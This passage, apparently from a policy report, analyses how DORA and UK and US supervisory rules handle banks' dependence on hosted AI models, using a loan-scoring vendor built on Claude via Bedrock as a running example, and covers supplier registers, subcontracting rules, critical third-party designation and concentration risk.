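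The firm then has to decide whether the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law. Most of the demanding rules apply only to services that support such functions. Lending is central to most banks, so software that scores loan applicants probably qualifies, even if loan officers could score applications by hand for a few weeks. The test depends on the importance of the function, not on how easily the bank could replace the software.

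Since firms make this judgement themselves, they may classify few AI services as critical. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The UK financial firms surveyed said third parties had implemented 33% of their AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, but rated only about 16% of those third-party uses as highly material. The UK is outside DORA, "material" is a different test from "critical", and the use of AI has grown since 2024. Still, if EU banks judge their AI services in a similar way, the strict rules would not apply to most of them.

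### Before the bank signs

Before it signs any ICT contract, the bank must check whether the service supports a critical or important function, identify the risks, investigate the supplier and look for conflicts of interest. If the service supports a critical or important function, Article 29 also requires the bank to assess concentration risk by considering whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank would end up with several contracts with the same supplier or closely connected suppliers.

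The second of these can be hard to answer. Suppose the bank already keeps its customer accounts on AWS and now buys scoring software that calls a model on Bedrock. Its new contract is with the vendor, so it still has only one contract with AWS, but an AWS outage could stop both services. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), which contains the detailed rules on subcontracting, partly addresses this by requiring the bank to consider whether a service depends on one or a few subcontractors. The bank can do so only if the vendor tells it which host the software uses.

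Article 29 also requires the bank to weigh the benefits and risks of letting the vendor subcontract, especially to companies outside the EU. The bank must assess whether a long or complex chain would make it harder for the bank to monitor the service or for authorities to supervise the bank.

### What the contract must contain

Article 30 lists the terms that every ICT contract needs. For example, the supplier must help during incidents, cooperate with supervisors and name the countries where it will process data. Contracts for critical functions need further terms, several of which conflict with the standard terms that hosts and developers offer. The vendor has probably accepted those standard terms.

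| What the bank's contract with the vendor must include | The problem if the software uses a hosted model |
|---|---|
| Precise performance targets | Anthropic provides Claude on Bedrock "as is" and does not promise accurate answers |
| Notice of anything that may materially affect the service | AWS promises notice before it discontinues Claude Platform on AWS only "where practicable" |
| Rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisors | The model runs in a host's data centre, which the vendor does not control |
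| A transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running | Anthropic can end its Bedrock terms without cause on 30 days' notice |

The vendor can promise the bank all of this, but it may be unable to keep the promise if the host or developer has not agreed to matching terms. A large bank can insist on such terms because it can take its business elsewhere, but the vendor has much less influence over AWS or Anthropic.

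DORA lets a bank and its supplier agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, which is likely in a shared data centre. Banks may also audit a supplier jointly. The register they must keep includes the date of the last audit, which can be the date of a joint audit but not of a certificate or the supplier's own internal audit report. A bank that relied entirely on a host's ISO certificates would have to enter 31 December 9999, the code for no audit.

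Article 28 also requires an exit strategy for critical functions. The bank must identify alternatives, test its plan and be able to leave without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of service to its customers. For the scoring software, the bank must plan for losing either the vendor or the model. If the vendor has to switch to another model, the software may still run but score applicants differently.

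### Ranks in the register

The bank must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and give it to its supervisor on request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the templates. Each supplier is ranked by its position in the chain. The bank's direct suppliers have rank 1, and subcontractors have rank 2 or higher.

In the regulation's example, a firm buys services A and B from supplier X, which uses subcontractor Y for service B only. The firm enters X alone for service A. For service B, it enters X at rank 1 and Y at rank 2. The scoring software would appear similarly, with the vendor at rank 1 and AWS at rank 2.

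The bank has to record only the subcontractors that "effectively underpin" a service supporting a critical or important function, including any whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. The register would include the host, because the software stops when Bedrock stops, but not the vendor's payroll company.

This test works well for outages but less well for errors. If a developer trained a model that treats some applicants unfairly, that fault would affect every score without interrupting the service. The regulation tells firms to consider continuity and security when they choose which subcontractors to record, but it does not mention the quality or fairness of the results.

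The register also contains little information about models. The bank chooses from 19 types of service, none of which is specific to AI, and gives every company in one chain the same type. The vendor, AWS and any developer on the list would all appear under "software as a service". The bank does not record the contract between the vendor and the host. It can add other information, such as the model's name and version, but is not required to.

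The bank must also obtain a standard identification code through the vendor for each subcontractor that is a company. This helps show whether the vendor can name the legal entity behind its model. A vendor that cannot will have trouble telling the bank who could change or withdraw the model.

### Conditions for subcontracting a critical function

The Delegated Regulation on subcontracting applies when a bank's vendor subcontracts all or a material part of a service that supports a critical or important function. The bank must decide before it signs the contract whether the vendor may subcontract the service. Before allowing this, it must satisfy itself that the vendor can identify its subcontractors, judge their abilities and monitor the risks they bring. The bank also needs enough expertise to monitor those risks itself, and it must assess what would happen if a subcontractor failed.

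The contract must then make the vendor responsible for its subcontractors' work and for keeping the service going if one of them fails. It must also require that the subcontractor give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the vendor does. If AWS is the vendor's subcontractor, the bank therefore needs a right to inspect AWS's part of the service, even if it has no contract with AWS for that part.

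When the vendor plans a material change to its subcontracting, it must tell the bank early enough for the bank to assess the risks. The contract sets a notice period, and the vendor may go ahead only if the bank approves or does not object before the period ends. If the vendor ignores an objection, the bank can have a right to end the contract.

These periods can conflict with terms further down the chain. Suppose the bank has 60 days to object and Anthropic gives the vendor 30 days' notice that it is ending their agreement. The vendor can switch models after 30 days without the bank's approval, or it can wait and leave the software without a model for a month. The vendor could avoid this by getting the bank to approve a second model and host in advance, which would also help the bank with its exit plan.

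A change of model may not trigger these rules at all. If the vendor replaces Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 on Bedrock, AWS still runs the model and Anthropic is still its developer, so no subcontractor has changed, although the scores may have. DORA's general terms require the vendor to give notice of a development that may materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. Whether that covers a new model depends largely on how the bank defines those levels. If the bank defined them to include results on a fixed set of past applications, the vendor would have to run the new model on that set and tell the bank if the results were worse. If the contract promised only 99.9% availability, the bank might not hear about the change.

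### The draft article that the Commission rejected

The draft subcontracting rules were stricter than the final ones. DORA assigned the drafting to the three European Supervisory Authorities, the EU bodies for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. They sent a draft to the European Commission in July 2024. Article 5 of that draft set conditions for the chain of subcontractors behind a critical function, including how the financial firm should monitor that chain. Article 5 of the final regulation instead covers material changes.

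The Commission rejected the draft in a letter dated 21 January 2025, days after DORA began to apply. Regulation Tomorrow's *DORA Commission rejects draft RTS on subcontracting ICT services* (2025) reports that the Commission published the letter ten days later. Article 30(5) of DORA allowed the authorities to specify what a firm must determine and assess when a supplier subcontracts a critical service. The Commission thought that monitoring the chain of subcontractors went beyond that power, so it wanted the draft's article on monitoring and a related recital removed.

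Industry had complained about the same article for practical reasons. According to PwC Legal, other parts of the draft covered only subcontractors handling material parts of a service, but commentators feared that Article 5 could cover even minor ones. Many thought this excessive for both financial firms and their suppliers. These complaints may help to explain why the Commission looked closely at the article, but it gave a different reason for the rejection. The rejection shows only that the authorities lacked the power to impose the duty, so it is poor evidence that the Commission thinks customers should not look far down a chain.

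In their opinion of March 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) accepted the change and acknowledged that it would bring the draft fully into line with their mandate. But they still expected firms to follow two existing rules, which require them to assess how long or complex chains affect monitoring (Article 29) and to make sure that recorded subcontractors have identification codes. The Commission adopted the shorter text on 24 March. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA* (2025), it entered into force on 22 July, so banks spent the first six months of DORA without detailed rules on subcontracting.

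The first recital of the final text still calls it "essential" for firms to identify the overall chain of subcontractors behind critical services. Another recital says they should focus continuously on the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service. Recitals help interpret a regulation but do not create duties, so neither replaces the removed article.

Under the operative rules, the bank must find out which companies are in the chain and assess the risks before it signs and periodically afterwards. The vendor monitors the subcontractors and reports to the bank. If AWS relies on another company to run Bedrock, the vendor would depend on AWS for information about that company. Financial law can therefore make the bank responsible for identifying distant suppliers, but the bank learns about their conduct mostly through other companies' reports.

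This division makes sense for a host, which has thousands of customers and could not answer detailed questions from their customers as well. It is less reassuring when the vendor is a small company with no more access to the host than the bank has. The bank remains fully responsible even if it relied on the vendor to assess the subcontractors.

### Whether the developer is a subcontractor

A developer can count as the vendor's subcontractor, as the bank's direct supplier, or as neither, depending on whether it provides an ongoing ICT service and who its contract is with. The rules define a supply chain as a sequence of contracts connected with the service, starting with the direct supplier.

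In a published answer, EIOPA, the European Supervisory Authority for insurance and pensions, explains that a software reseller that only supplies licences, without any ongoing ICT service, is not an ICT supplier under DORA. If the services do count as ICT services, the register entry depends on whether the bank has a direct contract with the provider. By analogy, a developer that only hands over a finished model looks like a seller of licences.

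But the analogy is not perfect, since EIOPA was writing about the reseller and not the company that made the software. In *Software distributors* (2023), someone asked ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, whether the distributor was the ICT supplier, or whether the software company became a direct supplier because the financial firm had accepted its licence. ESMA rejected the question without answering it there.

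If the bank buys scoring software from the vendor, the likely results are as follows. The vendor always has rank 1.

| How the vendor gets the model | The host | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Host-run service (Claude in Bedrock) | Subcontractor, rank 2 | Unclear, because it has a contract with the vendor but does not run the model |
| Developer-run service (Claude Platform on AWS) | Subcontractor if its machines or login service keep the software running, but probably not if it only sends bills | Subcontractor, rank 2 |
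| Self-deployment on rented machines | Subcontractor, rank 2 | Probably neither, unless it also supplies updates or support |
| Download onto the vendor's own machines | None, and the repository only stored the files | Neither |

The host-run service is the difficult case. AWS runs the model, so an outage at Anthropic need not affect the vendor's software, which suggests that Anthropic does not underpin the service. But the vendor also has a contract with Anthropic, which Anthropic can end at short notice. Losing the right to use the model would also stop the software, though more slowly than a power cut would. If the bank does count Anthropic as a subcontractor, Anthropic would have rank 2, the same as AWS, because the vendor has contracts with both.

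If the vendor switched from Claude to Alibaba's Qwen, the bank would have good reason to record AWS in the register and leave Alibaba out, because AWS itself sells Qwen on Bedrock. Alibaba would still have shaped the applicants' scores as much as Anthropic would have.

A cautious bank might want to list Anthropic anyway, since adding a row to a register takes little work. But treating a developer as a subcontractor for a critical function also triggers the rules on audits and notice, and the vendor would then have to persuade Anthropic to let the bank inspect it. Banks and vendors therefore have a reason to read the definition narrowly, and the developer is the company most likely to be left out of the register.

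If the bank builds the tool itself instead of buying it from a vendor, AWS becomes a direct supplier (rank 1) on Bedrock, and Anthropic may become one too. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is clearly a direct supplier because it runs the model under its own contract with the bank. The bank would then negotiate the DORA terms itself and would have a better chance of getting them than a small vendor would have.

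Subcontractors can also be left out of the register because of what the bank buys. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that banks need not list the ICT subcontractors of suppliers that do not provide ICT services themselves, according to Vixio's *EBA Q&As Clarify Key Areas of DORA Application*. For example, if a bank pays property valuers for written reports that they draft with a hosted model, the model's host and developer stay out of the register as long as the reports are not an ICT service. If the bank instead bought valuation software that used the same model for the same task, it might have to record the host. The background to the question in EBA's *Identification of ICT Service Providers* shows that firms had feared relying on ICT might turn an ordinary supplier into an ICT supplier and bring its subcontractors into the register.

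### Models that a bank uses without a contract

The gap is widest for open-weight models. A bank that downloads one and runs it on its own machines has a licence but no supplier that owes it a service. ESMA's *Art. 1 ust. 1 DORA* (2024) includes a question about software that financial firms use under licences they cannot negotiate, such as open-source licences. ESMA rejected that question too. On an ordinary reading, there is no ongoing service and the developer does not belong in the register.

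The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, wrote in October 2025 that pre-trained models "often do not involve formal contractual relationships" but still introduce third-party risk. It compared them to open-source software libraries, whose users have little recourse if they find a serious bug. It therefore wants firms to look beyond traditional outsourcing when they manage third-party risk.

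The Board also points out that open-weight models can make a firm less dependent on any one supplier. Once the bank has a copy of the model, the developer cannot raise the price, end the contract or change that copy. So a register that omits the developer may be accurate for the risks that DORA mainly addresses. The bank depends on its own machines and staff, and it must manage those risks in any case.

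The register doesn't help the bank with faults in the model. If other users discover that the model underrates certain borrowers, the developer has no contractual duty to warn the bank, because the two have no contract. The bank would have to follow the developer's announcements and test the model itself. If a vendor runs an open-weight model for the bank, the bank could require the vendor to do this work as a condition of their contract.

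Banks have little experience with such checks so far. When the Board reported, it found that firms made little use of generative AI for critical functions but were exploring new uses. It considered financial firms' limited ability to monitor AI companies one of the main reasons that risks in AI supply chains are hard to assess.

### Guidance in the UK, the US and from the Basel Committee

Other regulators share DORA's starting point, that a bank cannot outsource its responsibility, but they rely more on guidance than on detailed rules. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations in a 2021 supervisory statement, *Outsourcing and third party risk management*. It expects a bank to consider the effect of long subcontracting chains and to agree to material subcontracting only if the subcontractor gives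 the bank and the regulators equivalent rights of access and audit, which is close to the EU's rule. In December 2024, UK regulators also consulted on a register of material third-party arrangements, which would bring their system closer to the EU's.

The US approach is looser about subcontractors. In June 2023, the three federal banking agencies issued joint guidance on managing third-party relationships, from planning and selection through the contract and monitoring to termination. It advises banks to consider how much a supplier relies on subcontractors and how well the supplier manages them. Under this approach, the bank would examine how the vendor chooses and checks hosts and would have less need to examine each host itself, whereas the rejected EU article would have required the bank to examine hosts more directly.

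The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has no power to bind banks directly. In its 2021 principles on operational resilience, it asks banks to map the internal and external connections their critical operations depend on. The Financial Stability Board suggests that supervisors could use these maps to find AI services, which is sensible because a map can include things that a list of contracts leaves out. After a 2024 consultation, the Committee also published principles on third-party risk, with particular attention to suppliers further down the chain that matter for critical services. It leaves national authorities to turn the principles into rules.

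For the bank's scoring software, the EU rules would produce the most complete record of the companies involved, and the US guidance would leave the most to the bank's judgement. If the bank has instead downloaded an open-weight model, the US guidance is broader, because it defines a third-party relationship as a business arrangement "by contract or otherwise", while the EU's DORA register lists contractual arrangements. Even the US definition may not cover a developer that has never heard of the bank. If it did, the bank would have to assess the developer using only what the developer has published.

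## How financial regulators supervise suppliers that many firms share

A bank that follows DORA carefully will know which companies its loan-scoring software relies on, but not how many other banks rely on the same companies. Financial authorities worry about this concentration risk because a failure that one bank could cope with might stop payments across a country if it hit most banks at once. The EU and the UK have therefore given supervisors direct powers over some suppliers, known as critical third parties.

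### How sensible choices create a shared risk

Suppose twelve banks can each choose among three hosts, and every host has a 10% chance of a day-long outage in any year. One outage stops four banks if the banks are spread evenly across the hosts, and all twelve if they use the same one. Each bank's risk is 10% in both cases, and the average is 1.2 bank outages a year, so a regulator that examined the banks one by one would see no difference.

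When four banks are down, many people and businesses can still pay from an account elsewhere, but when all twelve are down, they can't. But if one host had an 8% risk instead of 10%, all twelve banks would be right to pick it, and each could easily justify the decision to its supervisor.

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 showed how a shared dependency can fail. Two automated processes interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a widely used database service in northern Virginia, so other programs could not find it. AWS restored the address within three hours, but the resulting disruption lasted most of the day. Press reports named Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland among the British companies whose online customers had trouble. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) says the outage affected numerous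 financial firms.

The three banks belong to one group, Lloyds Banking Group, so on their own they are weak evidence of a sector-wide failure. The distance between the banks and the outage matters more. AWS warned during the outage that some of its global features relied on the Virginia region, so a bank could have run its software in London and still been exposed. A single customer would struggle to discover such a dependency in advance. The UK's rules for critical third parties had been in force for more than nine months at the time, but they applied to no company because the Treasury had not yet named any.

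### The EU regime

Under Article 31 of DORA, the three European Supervisory Authorities decide which ICT suppliers are critical. They consider how badly a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services, and how important the firms that use it are. They also consider how much those firms rely on it for critical or important functions and how hard it would be to replace. A supplier they have not designated as critical can ask for that designation.

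Indirect reliance also counts. If fifty banks buy scoring software from fifty vendors that all use AWS, the authorities can count all fifty banks as relying on AWS, even though AWS has no contract with any of them for that service. Much of the authorities' evidence comes from the registers that banks must keep, so a developer is less likely to look critical if banks leave it out of their registers, as they may do when a host runs the model.

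In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, which had 19 suppliers.

| Type of supplier | Companies on the EU's first list |
|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecoms and data centres | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion (Digital Realty), Orange |
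| Financial data and business software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP |

One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer of each supplier. It can demand documents, interview staff, inspect offices and data centres, and issue recommendations. Outside the EU, it can inspect a site only if the supplier agrees and the local authorities do not object. For example, it would need Amazon's consent to send inspectors to Virginia after an outage like the one in October 2025.

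The lead overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. The fine is up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, and can be charged for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months, which is half a percent of a year's turnover.

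The fines do not apply to a supplier that refuses to follow the recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to agree to comply or explain why it won't, and the lead overseer can disclose publicly that it gave no answer or a poor one. National supervisors then warn the banks that use the supplier and expect them to take the risk into account.

As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of a service until the supplier has dealt with the risk, or to end their contracts. The EU therefore exercises its strongest power over a host through the host's customers. An order to stop using AWS altogether would probably do more damage than the problem it was meant to solve, and AWS knows that. But supervisors can also order a partial suspension, which would suit a cloud model marketplace much better because banks would have to stop using one hosted model but could keep using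 the rest of the platform.

### The UK regime

The EU's DORA covers only ICT suppliers, while the UK Treasury can designate any company whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury usually acts on the advice of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but the FCA notes that the Treasury can act without their recommendation.

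The Treasury did not use this power for 18 months. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published a report on AI in financial services. One of its three recommendations was that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by then.

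It acted earlier than that and designated companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups from 13 July 2026. This met only part of the committee's request, because none of them mainly develops AI. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the decision but said the government might one day need to consider designating specific AI firms.

The four companies must follow rules on governance, cyber security, supply-chain risk, system changes and incident handling. They must also follow six general principles, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) adds that they must send the regulators a yearly self-assessment. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026) lists further requirements, including tests of how the companies would cope with severe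 scenarios and staged incident reports to both the regulators and the affected firms.

If a supplier breaks the rules, UK regulators can criticise it publicly, attach conditions to its services or ban it from serving financial firms. The threat of a complete ban is hardly more credible than in the EU, because banks would lose their cloud services either way. Conditions are more practical, and in the UK they bind the supplier directly.

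HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) limits the oversight to systemic services, so most of what Amazon does is outside it. The Treasury told MPs that designation implies no judgement on the quality or security of a supplier's services. Banks keep all their existing duties, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) makes clear, and must still check AWS just as they would without this oversight.

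On 17 November, the Treasury designated five more critical third parties: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). This brought the total to nine, and the government expects the number to remain small. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are on both the EU and the UK lists.

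From 18 March 2027, UK firms will have to send regulators a yearly register of their material suppliers, which should make it easier to spot candidates for designation. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the regulators are also seeking views until 19 January 2027 on who should pay for the oversight. They have requested income figures from designated suppliers and from others that think they may be designated. In an earlier consultation, which drew 62 responses, suppliers mostly wanted to keep compliance costs down, while financial firms wanted more information and accountability from suppliers.

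### What to measure

A case study in the Financial Stability Board's 2025 report divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, trained models and applications. The Board considers chips the most concentrated layer and finds cloud computing highly concentrated too. It also notes that the largest technology companies now operate in several layers and may bundle their services or set prices that discourage customers from using other companies' technology.

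The best figures it found come from the 2024 survey of UK financial firms. The three most-used cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud usage. The top three model developers received 44% of all mentions by firms, a large rise from 18% in 2022. Mentions don't measure how much firms spent on a developer or how much they would suffer without it. The model figure is also two years old.

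The Board suggests indicators that authorities could collect to judge how dangerous a dependency is. A supplier becomes a risk to the whole system when three conditions combine: many firms use its service for important work, few companies offer that service, and firms cannot replace it quickly.

| What to assess | Examples of the Board's indicators | How it would apply to the loan-scoring software |
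|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in banks' recovery plans | Whether lending stops, or only slows down, when the model is unavailable |
| Concentration | Market shares; number of critical services that one supplier or a connected group supports | How many banks' vendors use the same host, and how many use the same model |
| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching; number of competing suppliers | How long the vendor needs to connect and test another model, or move to another host |
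| Systemic importance | Number of major banks, and share of the sector's assets, that depend on AI suppliers for critical operations | Whether the banks using the software are large enough for a failure to spread |

Few authorities collect this kind of information yet. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Many authorities asked firms about their outside AI suppliers, but few tried to assess how critical those suppliers were, and the Board found little evidence that anyone had studied in depth how easily firms could replace them. Authorities also tended to rely on the firms' own ratings of criticality. This has the same problem as the case of the twelve banks, where each may honestly rate a service as unimportant to itself even if all of them losing it on the same day would matter a great deal.

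In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 finance ministers about the risks of the most advanced AI models, mainly to cyber security. He also stressed that critical technology suppliers need to be resilient (Financial Stability Board, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026).

### Mapping the supply chain from public documents

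Researchers have also tried to measure concentration without help from regulators. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public sources to map the companies behind AI. They started with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for each one, month by month from November 2022, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs.

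The researchers checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found one error and could not check the other four because of problems such as deleted pages. After they removed organisations that appeared fewer than three times, the map had 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links.

The paper measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure that adds up the squares of each company's share of the links. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration.

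| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Share of links held by the top 10% | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All established links | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Cen and colleagues conclude that the supply chain is highly concentrated, most of all in computing and models. A small minority of companies do have most of the links. But the top 10% of companies in the models row is about 120 companies, and a bank that can choose among 120 suppliers is not locked in to one. The figures also count links regardless of their size, so a minor partnership announced in a press release counts the same as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

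The choice of starting points probably affects the result as well. Searching for 36 developers by name every month will make those 36 look central. The researchers acknowledge this bias but still treat 27.6 being below 36 as a sign of concentration, which is a weak inference for the same reason.

Their evidence that concentration is rising is also mixed. Between December 2022 and June 2026, two of their measures rose overall, including the share held by the top 10%. But they report that the equivalent number of equal companies rose too, which indicates less concentration. Both can happen when hundreds of small companies join a market that already has several large ones.

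The map is more useful to a supervisor for finding chokepoints. The researchers grouped organisations that deal mostly with one another into clusters, then counted each organisation's links to other clusters. Google had the most with 574, followed by OpenAI with 496 and Microsoft with 459. Anthropic had 350 and Amazon 263. OpenAI and Anthropic have more of these links than Amazon, but Amazon is a critical third party in both the EU and the UK, and they are not designated in either. Designation depends on how much financial firms rely on a supplier, while the map covers announcements from every industry and includes investors as well as customers.

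### When the service works but the answers are wrong

Both regimes are mainly designed to keep services running. Suppose twenty banks use the same model through several hosts, and a new version gives lower scores to self-employed applicants. Nobody would report an outage, because no service has stopped. A self-employed person refused by one bank would probably get the same answer from another. Applicants can shop around when banks make separate mistakes, but a shared model removes that protection, just as a shared host removes the protection of having an account at a second bank.

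The Financial Stability Board recognises that firms in financial markets that use similar models and data may buy and sell at the same time. Only a few of the authorities it surveyed collected any information about this problem.

EU and UK supervisors could reasonably extend their existing powers slightly and ask a host to warn financial customers before it replaces a model. The EU's criteria for designating critical suppliers mention the quality of financial services as well as their continuity, and a lead overseer's recommendations can cover quality requirements and how a supplier rolls out updates. The UK has rules on how critical third parties manage changes.

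But an authority that supervises resilience has no standard for deciding whether the new scores are fair. That is a job for the authorities that enforce the AI Act and the laws on lending and discrimination.

Continuity still matters for AI. The Board cites a 2024 working paper that found a link between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volumes and prices. If traders already relied on a chatbot that much in 2024, the failure of a model built into their systems would matter more.

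### Sectors without a financial supervisor

Financial supervisors know which firms they regulate, can require them to keep registers of their suppliers and can order them to drop one. Most users of hosted models have no such supervisor. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, but when a retailer uses a hosted model to rank job applicants, no authority collects a list of the retailer's suppliers. Without those lists, nobody can work out how many employers depend on the same model.

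The parts of the regime that work through customers would be the hardest to copy in other sectors. The EU's power to suspend a service depends on a regulator ordering firms to stop using it, so it would be of little use in a sector where no regulator can give that order. The UK's direct powers over suppliers would be easier to copy.

Financial supervision of shared suppliers also benefits other sectors when it improves the buildings, networks and software that all customers share. A retailer uses the same AWS data centres as a bank, so if the Bank of England makes AWS test its recovery plans, the retailer gains too. Other sectors are less likely to benefit from requirements for warnings, contract terms and incident reports, which AWS could limit to its financial customers. The EU's cybersecurity law, the NIS 2 Directive, also regulates cloud companies directly, whoever their customers are,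 but like financial supervision it concentrates on security and continuity.

A regulator might also collect the information from suppliers. The UK authorities are already asking suppliers how much they earn from systemic services to finance. A law for other sectors could require hosts to report how many customers in each industry use each model, which a host could estimate from its billing records. The regulator would have trouble seeing which uses were high-risk, but it could at least identify the models used across an entire industry.

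### Why no AI developer is on the lists

Neither the EU's first list nor the nine UK designations includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models, but the authorities chose them for their cloud services. The Treasury described the first four companies designated in the UK as the largest cloud suppliers to the UK financial sector.

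One explanation is that banks did not yet depend on the developers enough to justify designation. UK firms in the 2024 survey rated only about 12% of their uses of foundation models (large general-purpose models) as highly material. On that evidence, designating OpenAI in 2025 would have been premature. But the survey predates AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, now expects much of the critical infrastructure of financial services to run on AI by 2030.

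Another argument is that designating the host is enough, because the developer's model reaches the bank through the host. This argument holds fairly well for Claude in Bedrock because Amazon runs the model itself. The UK resilience rules could therefore apply to the service if it is important enough to count as systemic. The supply-chain risk rules might also lead Amazon to consider what would happen if Anthropic withdrew the model.

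Designating only the cloud company as a critical third party works badly for developer-run services such as Claude in Microsoft Foundry. If a mistake by Anthropic's engineers took the service down, Microsoft would be the critical third party, but Anthropic would have to make the repair. When a bank buys directly from Anthropic, there is no designated company in between. Basing designation on financial firms' total reliance on a developer across all delivery routes would be fairer and more consistent than basing it on the route. The UK could do this now, since its law does not restrict designation to cloud companies.

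Regulators also have reasons not to rush. Supervision costs money, and the rules would suit large developers better than small ones. A small developer might avoid financial customers to stay off a list, which would leave banks with fewer models to choose from. Keeping the lists short, as the Treasury intends, reduces this risk.

### Changing the model and leaving the host

A cloud model marketplace makes models easier to replace, so a vendor that keeps a second model ready can switch quickly if the first fails. This improves substitutability on the Board's indicators, so a regulator that looked only at models might conclude that marketplaces make finance safer.

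Leaving the host is harder because the vendor's data, access controls, network settings and monitoring tools are all on the host's platform, and the vendor may have promised to spend a certain amount there. Every extra model it uses through the same catalogue is one more thing to move. Using ten models on Bedrock protects the vendor if any one of them fails, but an outage like the one that hit AWS in October 2025 could make all ten unavailable.

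A vendor can guard against a cloud outage by using the same model on two hosts. If it relied on Claude, it could send its requests to Google whenever Amazon was down. Form3, the payments company that the Treasury designated in November, already runs its services on several clouds at once. This approach costs more, and the Board warns that too many suppliers can make a firm's systems harder to manage. Using two hosts also doesn't protect against a fault in the model.

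| What goes wrong | Who is affected | What would help the vendor | Whether the regimes cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host has an outage | Everyone using the affected services, whichever model they chose | The same or another model on a different host | Yes, if the host is a critical third party |
| The developer withdraws the model | Everyone who uses that model, on every host | Another model, which can be on the same host | Only indirectly, through the host's duties to manage its own suppliers |
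| The model scores some applicants unfairly | The banks and applicants that depend on it, on every host | Another model, if the vendor notices the fault | Mostly no |

Financial ties between hosts and developers complicate the choice further. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Cen and colleagues found documents linking Google with Anthropic in 44 of the 48 months they studied, and documents linking Microsoft with OpenAI in all 48. A vendor on Bedrock that switches from Amazon's Nova to Claude is moving to a model from a company that Amazon has invested in. A minority stake does not mean the two companies would fail together, and Claude would still have an independent development team. But DORA requires banks to consider whether their suppliers are closely connected, and a bank that counted Amazon and Anthropic as unrelated suppliers would overstate how far it had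 spread its risk.

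## Who must assess the risks, and with what information

Whether the bank's loan software treats applicants fairly is mainly a matter for the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, not for financial supervisors. These laws require four kinds of assessment, which in the loan example fall to the developer, the vendor and the bank. This is where the competing views on accountability first differ in practice, because a company can only assess what it can find out.

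### The four assessments

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks the model could pose across the EU. On the usual reading, Claude's provider is Anthropic. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unfair loan scoring is not one of the four, so a developer could do these assessments thoroughly without learning anything about how its model treats self-employed borrowers.

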